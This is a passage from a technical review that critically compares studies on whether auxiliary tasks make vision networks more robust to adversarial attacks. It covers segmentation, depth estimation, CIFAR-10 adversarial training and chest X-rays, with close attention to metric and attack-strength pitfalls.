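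### Gains with a lightly weighted auxiliary task

Mao and colleagues tested attacks on the main task alone, which their theorem doesn't cover. They trained networks with a weight of 1 on the main task and at most 0.1 on each auxiliary task, then attacked them with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

One set of experiments used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Adding image reconstruction to segmentation raised mIoU under 50-step PGD from 10.49% to 11.68%, and clean mIoU from 48.58% to 49.61%. The gain under attack was small, and both networks still lost more than three quarters of their clean mIoU. But mIoU also rose under other attacks, including 100-step PGD (10.15% to 11.22%) and Houdini, which targets mIoU directly (5.04% to 6.24%). With depth as the main task and segmentation as the auxiliary one, the depth error under 50-step PGD fell by 11% but was still five times the clean error.

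Their larger test used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many vision tasks. They chose 11 tasks and trained a network on each of the 110 combinations of a main and an auxiliary task, along with 11 single-task networks for comparison. They report that under 50-step PGD, adding the auxiliary task improved performance on the main task in 90 of the 110 pairs, with an average improvement of 10.23% across all pairs. Their detailed results show 88 gains, or 90 if two losses of less than 0.2% are counted as gains. Performance on clean images improved in 70 pairs.

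The choice of auxiliary task made a large difference. A model trained only on depth estimation had an error of 0.115 under attack. Adding segmentation cut this by 59%, to 0.047. Adding reshading, which predicts how light would fall on the surfaces in the scene, raised it to 0.124, even though it lowered the clean error by 12%. When segmentation was the main task, all ten auxiliary tasks raised mIoU under attack, from 13.4% to between 13.8% and 19.3%. Image reconstruction was the only main task that got worse on average.

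Mao and colleagues probably inflated the count of gains by the way they chose the weights. For each pair, they tried auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever gave the more robust network. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation set for making this choice. If auxiliary tasks had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two networks would still beat a single baseline two times out of three, or in about 73 of 110 pairs. The actual count of 88 or 90 is higher, but the ten pairs for each main task share one baseline, so a single baseline that was weak by chance could produce ten gains. Chance is less likely to explain gains as large as the 59% for depth.

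### Equal weights and a larger budget

Ghamizi and colleagues used the same 11 Taskonomy tasks and the same encoder, a ResNet-18, but gave every task in a network equal weight. They trained 935 models, each with a main task and one or more auxiliary tasks. Their standard attack was 25-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, twice the budget Mao and colleagues used.

To compare tasks with different units, they measured each network's relative task vulnerability:

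relative vulnerability = average over images of (error under attack − clean error) / clean error

The table gives results for five main tasks when the attacker targets only the main task. Each range covers the four possible auxiliary tasks. A value of 5 means the attack raised the error to about six times its clean value. For segmentation, the error is 1 − IoU. Auto-PGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs.

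| Main task | PGD, alone | PGD, with auxiliary task | Auto-PGD, alone | Auto-PGD, with auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Depth along the camera axis | 5.61 | 5.28–6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50–24.98 |
| Straight-line depth | 6.40 | 5.93–8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08–26.00 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43–9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99–17.76 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93–19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4–171.8 |

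In the PGD results of Ghamizi and colleagues, adding an auxiliary task lowered vulnerability in 11 of the 20 pairs of main and auxiliary tasks. Every auxiliary task lowered it for surface normals and occlusion edges (outlines where one surface hides another), but every one raised it for segmentation. The two depth tasks gave mixed results. These results support the paper's more cautious claim that adding tasks doesn't reliably help. The paper also says that, for each task, the single-task network is no more vulnerable than the networks with auxiliary tasks, which is true only of segmentation.

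They also attacked both tasks at once, which made some main tasks look safer than they were. With segmentation as the auxiliary task, depth along the camera axis had a vulnerability of 1.99 under the joint attack, far below the single-task network's 5.61. When the attacker targeted depth alone, the two-task network's vulnerability was 5.74, slightly higher than the single-task network's.

### How a better network can get a worse score

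Relative vulnerability is the increase in error under attack divided by the clean error, so a network can score worse because it is better on clean images. In Mao and colleagues' segmentation results, the single-task network had an mIoU of 43.19% on clean images and 13.36% under attack. Adding surface normals as a second task raised these to 46.35% and 16.63%, but relative vulnerability, calculated from these averages, also rose, from 0.53 to 0.55.

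The same thing happens with most of the other auxiliary tasks. All ten improved segmentation both on clean images and under attack, yet nine of the ten increased its relative vulnerability. The only exception was depth along the camera axis. A researcher who applied Ghamizi and colleagues' measure to Mao and colleagues' data would therefore conclude that auxiliary tasks usually harm segmentation. (Ghamizi and colleagues average the ratio over individual images, which could give slightly different numbers.)

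This could explain their own segmentation result. IoU can't fall below zero, so an attack that completely destroys the segmentation gives a relative vulnerability of clean IoU / (1 − clean IoU), which is 0.82 for a clean IoU of 45% and about 0.97 for 49%. The reported range of 0.82 to 0.97 would therefore result if PGD ruined every network's segmentation and the auxiliary tasks had improved clean IoU by a few points. Their main tables don't include clean scores, so this is only a possibility, but the apparent harm also nearly disappears under Auto-PGD.

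Both measures are valid. Relative vulnerability measures how much an attack degrades a network's performance, and the score under attack measures how well the network still performs. A developer choosing between two networks for use under attack needs the score under attack.

### Auto-PGD and the result for edges

For edges, the single-task network was the most vulnerable under PGD, at 22.57, but the least vulnerable under Auto-PGD, at 81.77. The networks with auxiliary tasks scored between 135.4 and 171.8 under Auto-PGD.

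Clean errors can't explain this reversal, because a network's clean error is the same whichever attack is used. Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD multiplied the single-task network's vulnerability by 3.6 and the two-task networks' by 8 to 11. PGD had evidently missed much more of the damage in the networks with auxiliary tasks, which suggests gradient masking.

Some of the variation under Auto-PGD is noise. Ghamizi and colleagues list the single-task networks twice, once beside the equally weighted networks and once beside networks with tuned weights. A single-task network has no task weights to balance, so the two entries should agree, but for edges they are 81.77 and 68.06. The gap between 81.77 and 135.4 is much larger than the gap between these two entries.

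The benefit for surface normals persisted under Auto-PGD with all four auxiliary tasks, which makes it the study's best evidence for a real gain. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude more broadly that every single-task network has at least one less vulnerable counterpart with an auxiliary task. The edge results contradict this with both equal and tuned weights. With tuned weights, the single-task network scored 68.06 and the best two-task network scored 78.65.

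### Tuned task weights and the weighted attack

Ghamizi and colleagues then replaced the equal weights with weights that Amir Zamir and colleagues, who created Taskonomy, had tuned for each combination of tasks. The tuned weights seemed to be an excellent defence under PGD. Vulnerability fell in all 20 pairs, and every two-task network became less vulnerable than the single-task network for the same main task. For depth along the camera axis with segmentation as the auxiliary task, vulnerability fell from 5.74 to 1.25.

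Under Auto-PGD, that last network's vulnerability was 18.27, almost 15 times higher. Tuned weights now gave a lower vulnerability than equal weights in 11 of the 20 pairs, a higher one in eight and the same in one. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to gradient masking. They also suggest that PGD concentrates on whichever task dominates the joint loss, and that tuned weights reduce this dominance. That could explain the gains under a joint attack, but not those under an attack on the main task alone, which does not use the auxiliary loss.

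They call Auto-PGD an adaptive attack, but it adapts its step size to the progress of the attack and needs no knowledge of the defence. For an attack designed around several tasks, they propose Weighted Gradient Descent (WGD), which rebalances the tasks as it runs:

1. For each attacked task, divide the current loss by the loss on the unaltered image.
2. Divide this ratio by its average over all the attacked tasks.
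3. Multiply the task's input gradient by the result, then combine the gradients and take the next step.

The published formula seems to work against the attack's stated aim of damaging every targeted task, including those that contribute little to the joint loss. Suppose the attack has doubled the segmentation loss and quadrupled the depth loss. The ratios are 2 and 4, with an average of 3, so segmentation gets a weight of 0.67 and depth gets 1.33. The next step concentrates on depth, which the attack has already damaged more. Ghamizi and colleagues adapted the ratio from a method for balancing tasks during training, where losses fall and a small ratio means a task is learning quickly. Losses rise during an attack, so a small ratio means the attack has done less damage to that task. Dividing by the ratio instead of multiplying would match the stated aim.

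WGD was much stronger than PGD in these tests, but the weighting can't be the whole reason. With only one task, the weight is always 1, so WGD should perform the same as PGD. Yet the vulnerability of the single-task edge network was 22.57 under PGD and 90.19 under WGD, which means the two attacks must also have differed in some other setting. The results still show that 25-step PGD was too weak for these networks, but they don't show that rebalancing the tasks makes an attack stronger.

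Training on several related tasks can also help an attacker. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes a generator that learns to produce a separate perturbation for each task of a network with a shared encoder. On indoor photographs, training the generator on all the tasks together usually gave stronger attacks than training it on one task at a time.

### Which differences between the two studies were tested

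Mao and colleagues concluded that auxiliary tasks usually help, and Ghamizi and colleagues that they don't do so reliably. Their experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Mao and colleagues | Ghamizi and colleagues | Variation tested by Ghamizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary weight | 0.1 or 0.01, chosen for robustness | Equal to the main task's | Zamir's tuned weights |
| L-infinity budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 to 32/255 |
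| Norm | L-infinity | L-infinity | L2 |
| PGD | 50 steps of 1/255 | 25 steps of 2/255 | Auto-PGD and WGD |
| Encoder | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | Larger ResNets, Wide-ResNet, Xception |
| Main measure | Score under attack | Rise relative to clean error | Task-specific scores, in an appendix |

The budget probably accounts for part of the disagreement, since Ghamizi and colleagues found that the benefit became unreliable above 4/255, the budget Mao and colleagues used. The edge results show that the attack matters too. The norm can't explain the disagreement, because both main sets of results came from L-infinity attacks.

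The benefit that Ghamizi and colleagues found under L2 attacks is also less informative than it looks, because they give the same budget, 8/255, for L2 and L∞ attacks. On a 256 × 256 colour image, the size Mao and colleagues used, changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 13.9, about 440 times an L2 budget of 8/255. If Ghamizi and colleagues did use 8/255 as their L2 budget, switching from L∞ to L2 changed the perturbation's size far more than its shape, and the benefit may have appeared simply because the attack was tiny.

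Architecture may also matter. With the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 encoders, 80% of the two-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task. This comparison again uses relative vulnerability, so lower clean errors could explain some of the difference.

The most important difference for auxiliary training is the weight on the auxiliary losses, and the published comparisons don't settle how it affects robustness. Mao and colleagues chose small weights to protect the main task, while Zamir and colleagues tuned theirs for clean performance. A fair test would train networks with weights of 0.1 and 0.01, choose between them on a validation set, attack the main task with Auto-PGD at both budgets, and report both clean and attacked scores. Mao and colleagues didn't run Auto-PGD, but their networks might do well against it, since their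 gains on Cityscapes held up under several other attacks.

In the preprint of their paper, Ghamizi and colleagues say they left out Cityscapes because segmentation-focused datasets vary less and are weak even against single-task attacks. So they did not test whether the small gains on street scenes would hold up. Neither study appears to have been directly retested in 2025 or 2026. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, from August 2026, describes the positive effects of multi-task learning on robustness as "quite well-explored", but the studies it cites for this claim were published in 2022 or earlier.

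### Shortcuts for choosing an auxiliary task

Since results depend so much on the pair of tasks, a developer would like to predict which auxiliary task will help without training and attacking every combination. Ghamizi and colleagues propose three shortcuts and report how well each correlates with the vulnerability it is meant to predict:

- Train for 50 epochs instead of 150 (correlation 0.55).
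- Test the combinations on a ResNet-18 before training a ResNet-50 (0.94).
- Compare only the clean performance on the main task (0.98).

The last two correlations look almost perfect, but the calculation seems to pool main tasks whose vulnerabilities differ widely. The published p-values are consistent with a sample of 25 networks, which would be five for each of five main tasks. Vulnerability is about 0.9 for segmentation, whatever the auxiliary task, and between 13 and 23 for edges, so any measure that merely distinguishes segmentation from edges will correlate strongly with vulnerability across the whole sample.

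In the PGD results for equally weighted networks, differences between main tasks account for about 92% of the variance in the 25 values. A shortcut that ignored the auxiliary task and always predicted the main task's average would therefore have a correlation of about 0.96, so correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 are no evidence that a shortcut can rank auxiliary tasks. Clean performance has a further advantage because clean error is also the denominator of relative vulnerability.

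A more useful test would calculate the correlation separately for each main task, which Mao and colleagues' results make possible for clean performance. For segmentation, choosing auxiliary tasks by clean performance would have worked well, because the two with the best clean scores, surface normals and depth along the camera axis, also gave the two best scores under attack. For depth along the camera axis, it would have failed badly, because reshading gave the lowest clean error of the ten auxiliary tasks and the highest error under attack. Across those ten networks, the correlation between clean and attacked error was about −0.5, so networks that were worse on clean images tended to do better under attack.

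The pooled correlation of 0.55 for shorter training is even less encouraging than it looks, because pooling should have raised that figure too. Results from a smaller encoder may still predict those from a larger one well, but the published correlation can't establish that they do.

### Segmentation with depth learned from video

Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) reported a much larger benefit in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*. Their main task was segmentation, trained on 2,975 labelled images from Cityscapes. Their auxiliary task was depth estimation, trained without depth labels on 28,937 images from KITTI, a separate collection of driving videos.

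The network learns depth by comparing neighbouring video frames. It predicts the distance to each pixel, while another network predicts how the camera moved between frames. The two predictions determine where each point should appear in the next frame. The training loss measures the difference between the current frame and a reconstruction made from its neighbours using these positions. Good depth estimates make the reconstruction accurate, so the video supplies the training signal.

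Klingner and colleagues scaled the gradients that each head passes back to the shared encoder, instead of weighting the losses. In the network they tested most, depth had a weight of 0.9 and segmentation only 0.1, almost the reverse of Mao and colleagues' approach. Clean mIoU on Cityscapes still rose from 63.5% to 67.4%.

For robustness, they report the share of its clean mIoU that a network keeps under attack:

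| FGSM budget | Segmentation alone | With depth |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 29.6% | 52.2% |
| 8/255 | 9.6% | 31.9% |
| 16/255 | 2.4% | 14.5% |

At 4/255, these shares correspond to an mIoU of about 19% for the single-task network and 35% for the network trained with depth, so the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of measure. FGSM takes only one step, but Klingner and colleagues also plotted results for a version of PGD, where the network trained with depth again kept a larger share. They did not check for gradient masking with transferred examples or an adaptive attack.

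It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning depth, because the two-task network was trained on street scenes from KITTI that the baseline never saw. In one control, Klingner and colleagues set the weight on depth to zero, so that no depth gradient reached the encoder, but still passed the KITTI images through it. Clean segmentation on Cityscapes was still better than the baseline's. The encoder uses batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using averages over the current batch, so the extra images changed its behaviour without teaching it anything about depth. Klingner and colleagues conclude that at least part of the benefit comes from the variety of the data.

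They report only clean performance for this control. Attacking it would help separate the effect of the extra images from that of the depth task. They did test robustness with other weights, and the gain on Cityscapes was nearly the same when depth had a weight of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. If learning depth were the main cause, one might expect its weight to matter more.

### Comparing two tasks' outputs to detect an attack

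A second task can also help detect attacks after training, since an attack may change one task's output more than the other's and make the two disagree. Earlier work by Klingner and others compared the edges in segmentation and depth outputs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* applies the idea to object detection, which draws a box around each object, and instance segmentation, which outlines each object's pixels.

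The method counts a box and an outline as consistent if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 50%. It calculates the share of each model's detections that have a consistent match, then takes the harmonic mean of the two shares as the image's score. If the score falls below a threshold, the method flags the image as attacked.

The researchers tested 30 pairs of models on driving scenes. They attacked one model in each pair using 40-step PGD with an L-infinity bound of 16/255. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked image gets a lower consistency score than a random clean one. It was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best pairs.

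Pairs with similar encoders worked best, which seems surprising because attacks transfer more easily between similar models. One attack on an object detector cut its average precision from 30.2 to 0.18. It also cut the average precision of a segmentation model with the same type of encoder from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models reported different false objects, so their outputs no longer matched. Such a mismatch can reveal an attack even when the attack defeats both tasks.

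These experiments used a separate model for each task, so they don't show what happens when two heads share one encoder. The system also only detects that something is wrong with the image and doesn't recover the right answer. The second model has to keep running after training, unlike an ordinary auxiliary head.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to make the two outputs agree. Attacking both models at once raised the consistency score to 0.34, from 0.1 or less for attacks on one model. Clean images scored 0.91. Adding a term to the attack that rewards agreement raised the score to 0.52. When the researchers gave this term nearly all the weight, the detector's AUC fell to 0.95, which is still high. However, the term compares the models' candidate objects before filtering, whereas the detector compares the final boxes and outlines. An attack that imitated the final comparison more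 closely might evade the detector more often.

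## Experiments that add auxiliary tasks to adversarial training

The ordinarily trained networks in the previous section lost much of their performance under strong attacks, even with a helpful auxiliary task. A developer who needs robustness would therefore start from adversarial training, and several groups have tested whether adding an auxiliary task improves it.

### Choosing what to attack during training

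With two tasks, the developer has to choose whether the training attack should raise the main loss, the auxiliary loss or their sum. The auxiliary head can train on the attacked images, the original ones or both.

A joint attack on the sum of the main and auxiliary losses usually raises the main loss by less than an attack on the main loss alone, so the main classifier trains against weaker attacks than it will face later. However, a joint attack produces more varied perturbations. In Lee and Lee's model, an auxiliary task suppresses non-robust features on attacked inputs and strengthens them on clean ones, which is a reason to give the auxiliary head attacked images.

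Experiments have given conflicting results on which losses to attack. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) concludes that attacking both losses works best. Ghamizi and colleagues found the opposite in their 2023 work on Guided Adversarial Training (GAT). They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one of three auxiliary tasks: working out how 16 pieces of an image had been scrambled (jigsaw), predicting the image's rotation, or deciding whether the image shows a vehicle or an animal. The table gives robust accuracy under ten-step PGD with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, which was 39.09% without an auxiliary task.

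| Auxiliary task | Training attack on main loss | On both losses | On auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 32.95% | 17.20% | 1.64% |
| Rotation | 36.13% | 24.80% | 12.22% |
| Vehicle or animal | 48.38% | 36.50% | 41.98% |

Scores were 11 to 16 points lower when the attack targeted both losses than when it targeted the main loss alone. The 41.98% is surprising because training against an attack designed only to make vehicles look like animals should do little to help a classifier tell an attacked cat from a dog. Yet this network scored higher than the one without an auxiliary task, which trained against attacks on all ten classes. A stronger test attack might reverse that result.

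### Rotation prediction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, chose rotation prediction because it should favour shape. Texture may be enough to recognise a zebra, but not to tell whether it is upside down. They trained a 40-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 in L-infinity, raising the sum of the classification and rotation losses.
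2. Compute the classification loss on the attacked image.
3. Rotate the attacked image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and have a separate head predict the angle of each copy.
4. Add half the average rotation loss to the classification loss, and update the weights.

The test attack targeted only the classifier. Robust accuracy rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. The robust accuracies were the same under 20 and 100 steps of PGD, and a gradient-free attack gave no sign of gradient masking. The gain in robust accuracy grew as the researchers increased the test attack's perturbation budget from 4/255 to 10/255.

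They report that including the rotation loss in the training attack was optional, so the extra computation in step 1 doesn't explain the gain. Step 3 is harder to rule out as the cause, because it trains the encoder on four orientations of every attacked image while the baseline sees only one. Caruana's shuffle would help here, because with randomly reassigned angles the encoder would process the same images but learn nothing about orientation.

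Hendrycks and colleagues also added rotation prediction to TRADES. Their best combination scored 7.79 points higher than plain adversarial training but only 1.22 points higher than TRADES alone. TRADES by itself therefore added about 6.6 points, and rotation prediction lost most of its benefit when combined with TRADES. With 10,000 test images, a difference of 1.22 points is not far above sampling error.

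### Training on the auxiliary task first

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, trained on the auxiliary task before the main one. They used rotation, jigsaw and Selfie, in which the network picks the patch that fills a gap in the image. They then adversarially trained a whole ResNet-50, whose first three blocks started with the pretrained weights, to classify CIFAR-10 images. They tested it with 20-step PGD, using the settings of Hendrycks and colleagues.

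| Pretraining | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| On clean images | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| On attacked images | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |

Pretraining added two to four points, but it made little difference whether the auxiliary task used clean or attacked images. A second table in the paper gives a different figure, 48.83%, for the network in the bottom right cell, so differences of less than a point mean little.

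Some of the gain may come from how Chen and colleagues chose which version of each network to keep. They kept the one with the highest clean accuracy, which came at epoch 99 of 100 for the baseline and between epochs 45 and 60 for the pretrained networks in the table. Robust accuracy on new images often falls late in adversarial training, so this choice may have put the baseline at a disadvantage.

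In a further test that is more informative about features, the researchers froze the blocks that they had pretrained on attacked images and adversarially trained only the remaining layers. Robust accuracy was 45.10% with rotation, 37.65% with Selfie and 32.59% with jigsaw. The rotation network came within about two points of the baseline, so its frozen blocks had evidently learned many features that were both robust and useful for classifying objects. Ordinary training did not preserve the robust features, however. When the researchers retrained the whole network without attacks, robust accuracy fell to zero for all three tasks.

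Chen and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of input-gradient alignment. Pretraining on all three tasks together gave 49.53% robust accuracy. When they added a term that pushed the tasks' input gradients towards perpendicular, robust accuracy rose to 52.22% and clean accuracy fell from 84.44% to 83.00%. This fits the idea that tasks with less aligned gradients help robustness, but the theorem of Mao and colleagues is about attacks on several tasks at once, and the attacker here targeted only the final classifier.

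Their best robust accuracy, 54.64%, came from averaging the predictions of three networks, one for each pretraining task. This triples the computation needed for each prediction, and averaging three networks with the same pretraining might also beat using one. Ghamizi and colleagues quote 51.56% for a ResNet-50 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. That figure probably refers to this ensemble, in which case AutoAttack, a stronger attack, lowered its score by about three points.

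### Segmentation and depth on street scenes

Mao and colleagues added adversarial training to their Cityscapes experiments, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an auxiliary weight of 0.01. Adversarial training on segmentation alone raised mIoU under the Houdini attack from 5.04% to 17.05%, and adding depth estimation raised it to 19.45%. With depth as the main task and segmentation as the auxiliary one, the depth error under attack fell by 8.4%, from 2.85 to 2.61, and was the same under all three attacks. On clean images, mIoU rose from 41.95% to 43.27% and the depth error fell from 2.24 to 2.07.

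The two-task networks also got more training. For each batch, the single-task network trained on one set of attacked images, while the two-task network trained on that set and then on a second set made by attacking both losses. At a weight of 0.01, the second update may have done little more than repeat the first.

A network with image reconstruction as its auxiliary task serves as a control. It got the same double updates, but its mIoU under the Houdini attack was only 17.36%. Extra updates alone therefore don't seem to explain the gain from the depth task, although there was only one network for each combination of tasks.

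### How Guided Adversarial Training works

GAT adds two things to adversarial training with an auxiliary task: automatic loss weights and a penalty on how the tasks' gradients relate. For each batch, Ghamizi and colleagues do the following:

1. If the auxiliary task is self-supervised, transform the images, for example by rotating them. Other auxiliary tasks use extra labels and leave the images alone.
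2. Attack the main loss with ten-step PGD.
3. Compute each task's loss on both the clean and the attacked images.
4. Add the penalty, choose the weights and update the network.

They discard the auxiliary heads after training.

The weights come from the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It computes the gradient of each loss with respect to the network's parameters, then looks for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2) get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their weighted sum is (0.8, 0.4). The dot product of this sum with each gradient is 0.8, so a small step in the opposite direction to the sum lowers both losses by about the same amount. If the sum is zero, the network is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no direction lowers every loss at once.

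This procedure doesn't prioritise the main task. If the auxiliary gradient shrinks to zero, MGDA gives the auxiliary loss all the weight, and training stalls even if the main classifier could still improve. Minimising only the main task's worst-case loss would also reach a Pareto-stationary point, probably a better one for a developer who doesn't need the auxiliary answers.

For gradients g₁ and g₂ at an angle φ, the penalty is:

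(1 − cos²φ) × ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

Ghamizi and colleagues call this a curvature measure, although it contains only first derivatives. If the gradients are equally long, it simplifies to (1 − cos φ)², which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Training with the penalty therefore pushes such gradients toward alignment, but the researchers' own theorem implies that aligned input gradients make a joint attack more effective. Their measurements don't settle whether alignment helps or hurts robustness. Among adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy was higher when the cosine was lower and also when the penalty was lower. These trends conflict if the gradients are equally long, but both can hold if, for example, the gradients mostly oppose each other and differ greatly in length.

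The penalty improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy. Without the penalty, the vehicle-or-animal network scored 44.34% under PGD and 83.47% on clean images. With it, the network scored 48.38% and 73.70%. The network with no auxiliary task scored 39.09% and 74.49%, lower on both measures than the vehicle-or-animal network without the penalty.

### Results on CIFAR-10

GAT achieved its best robust accuracy, 56.21% with a ResNet-50, using rotation and vehicle-or-animal together. Of the seven combinations of the three auxiliary tasks tested, only this one and vehicle-or-animal alone beat the network without an auxiliary task. Jigsaw was especially harmful in combination with other tasks. Adding it to vehicle-or-animal cut robust accuracy from 48.38% to 16.13%.

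All seven results come from ten-step PGD. Tests with stronger attacks cover only the single auxiliary tasks:

| Encoder and attack | No auxiliary task | Jigsaw | Vehicle or animal | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 39.09% | 32.95% | 48.38% | 36.13% |
| ResNet-50, Auto-PGD | 40.00% | 23.00% | 40.90% | 21.00% |
| ResNet-50, AutoAttack | 27.01% | 29.63% | 32.54% | 13.82% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 42.52% | 32.75% | 46.6% | 41.06% |
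| WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | 36.29% | 15.99% | 34.44% | 25.72% |

AutoAttack cut the benefit of the vehicle-or-animal task on the ResNet-50 from 9.3 points to 5.5. On the larger WideResNet, the task's gain of four points became a loss of two under AutoAttack, and the other auxiliary tasks did much more harm. The 56.21% result would fall to about 40% if AutoAttack lowered it by as much as it lowered the vehicle-or-animal result.

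The table also reports inconsistent accuracies for the jigsaw network, 29.63% under AutoAttack and 23.00% under Auto-PGD. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under Auto-PGD on the same images with the same settings.

Jigsaw and rotation may have done badly because step 1 of the published algorithm replaces the batch with the transformed images, so the main head also has to classify scrambled or rotated pictures. Clean accuracy fell from 74.49% to 43.99% with jigsaw and to 56.51% with rotation, but hardly changed with vehicle-or-animal, which leaves the images alone. In Hendrycks and colleagues' design, only the rotation head receives rotated copies, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. The poor GAT results for rotation may therefore come from how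 the method presents the images rather than from the task itself.

The benefit of the vehicle-or-animal task needs a different explanation, because its labels add no information to the class labels: a truck is always a vehicle. The extra loss penalises confusing a truck with a frog more than confusing it with a car. Splitting the ten classes into two random groups would show whether the meaning of the groups matters.

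Robust accuracy also depends on the loss weights, but MGDA isn't consistently the best way to set them. With the vehicle-or-animal task, MGDA gave 48.38% robust accuracy, almost the same as another weighting method, IMTL (48.21%). With jigsaw, it gave 32.95%, the lowest of the five weighting methods compared, while equal weights gave 40.5%. With rotation, three of the other four methods did better than MGDA.

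### The comparison with other defences

Ghamizi and colleagues report that GAT outperforms eight other forms of adversarial training, but their versions of those methods did unusually badly. Their version of Chen and colleagues' pretraining scored 27.30%, whereas the original paper reports about 50% with the same kind of encoder and more attack steps. Adding unlabelled images lowered robust accuracy from 39.09% to 21.98%, although Ghamizi and colleagues describe extra data as a well-established way to raise it.

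Some of the scores listed for competing methods also appear to come from different networks. The scores for the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, 36.50% under attack and 75.20% on clean images, are identical to those given elsewhere for the vehicle-or-animal task with an attack on both losses. The entries for TRADES and for a faster form of adversarial training also match results for networks trained with the vehicle-or-animal task. If all these entries do come from networks trained with that task, the comparison doesn't test the three methods as originally proposed.

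The gain over the researchers' own baseline is more reliable. Across three training runs, the results under PGD varied by only about 0.1 points, both with the vehicle-or-animal task and with no auxiliary task, so random variation in training can't explain the gain, although a weak attack still could.

### Chest X-rays

GAT also produced a large gain on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The main task was to detect one condition, and the auxiliary task was to detect another condition, predict the patient's age or gender, or solve one of the self-supervised puzzles. The measure is AUC, the chance that an X-ray with the condition scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. With a budget of 4/255, adding gender prediction raised the robust AUC for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from 50.00% to 83.00%.

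Most of this improvement seems to come from fixing a failed baseline. Without the auxiliary task, the network had a *clean* AUC of only 58.76%, so it had barely learned to detect atelectasis. Adding the gender task raised the clean AUC to 83.35%.

The attack may also have been too weak. A working attack lowers the scores of X-rays with the condition and raises the scores of the rest, which should reduce the AUC. Yet 7 of the 21 networks had a higher AUC under attack than on clean images. For atelectasis with rotation, the AUC was 78.32% under attack and 74.50% on clean images.

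The auxiliary task lowered robust AUC in 6 of the 18 pairs:

| Main task | Without auxiliary task | Auxiliary tasks that lowered robust AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 50.00% | Age (46.26%) |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 55.69% | Rotation (52.59%), cardiomegaly (52.74%), pneumothorax (47.40%), gender (31.46%) |
| Pneumonia | 38.70% | Pneumothorax (32.25%) |

As an auxiliary task, predicting gender gave the largest gain for atelectasis and the largest loss for edema. Ghamizi and colleagues chose cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (air around the lung) as auxiliary tasks because these conditions often occur with atelectasis and edema. Both tasks improved results for atelectasis and worsened them for edema, so co-occurrence didn't predict which auxiliary task would help.

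### Small training sets

An auxiliary task might help most when labelled images are scarce. Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 and then adversarially fine-tuned them on 10% of it. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 8.37% with no auxiliary task, 15.01% with the rotation task, 22.42% with the vehicle-or-animal task and 32.41% with the jigsaw task.

These gains depend heavily on the attack. The vehicle-or-animal network scored 42.68% against four steps of PGD, nearly twice its score against ten, and even ten steps may be too few to measure its robustness accurately. Under AutoAttack, the apparent advantage with scarce data almost disappeared. Among networks trained with 10% of the data, the vehicle-or-animal network scored 15.00% and the network with no auxiliary task scored 14.27%, while the jigsaw and rotation networks both scored below 12%.

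### Extra images and the current level of robustness

Extra training images are the main alternative to an extra task. Chen and colleagues combined the two by pretraining on more unlabelled images. Increasing the number of these images from 30,000 to 150,000 raised robust accuracy from 49.64% to 50.61%.

Generated images have since allowed much larger training sets. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an online listing of benchmark results, gives the top RobustBench score for CIFAR-10 as 71.1% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The network dates from 2023. It used 50 million extra synthetic images and had a clean accuracy of 93.27%, according to a copy of the RobustBench table in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. Neither page is the leaderboard itself, so a newer network may have scored higher.

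That is about 20 points above the 50.4% that Hendrycks and colleagues reached with rotation prediction, which they measured under the weaker PGD attack. The comparison is unfair to auxiliary tasks because the top entry also uses a far larger network. An auxiliary task can use images a developer already has, so in principle it could add to the benefit of generated images.

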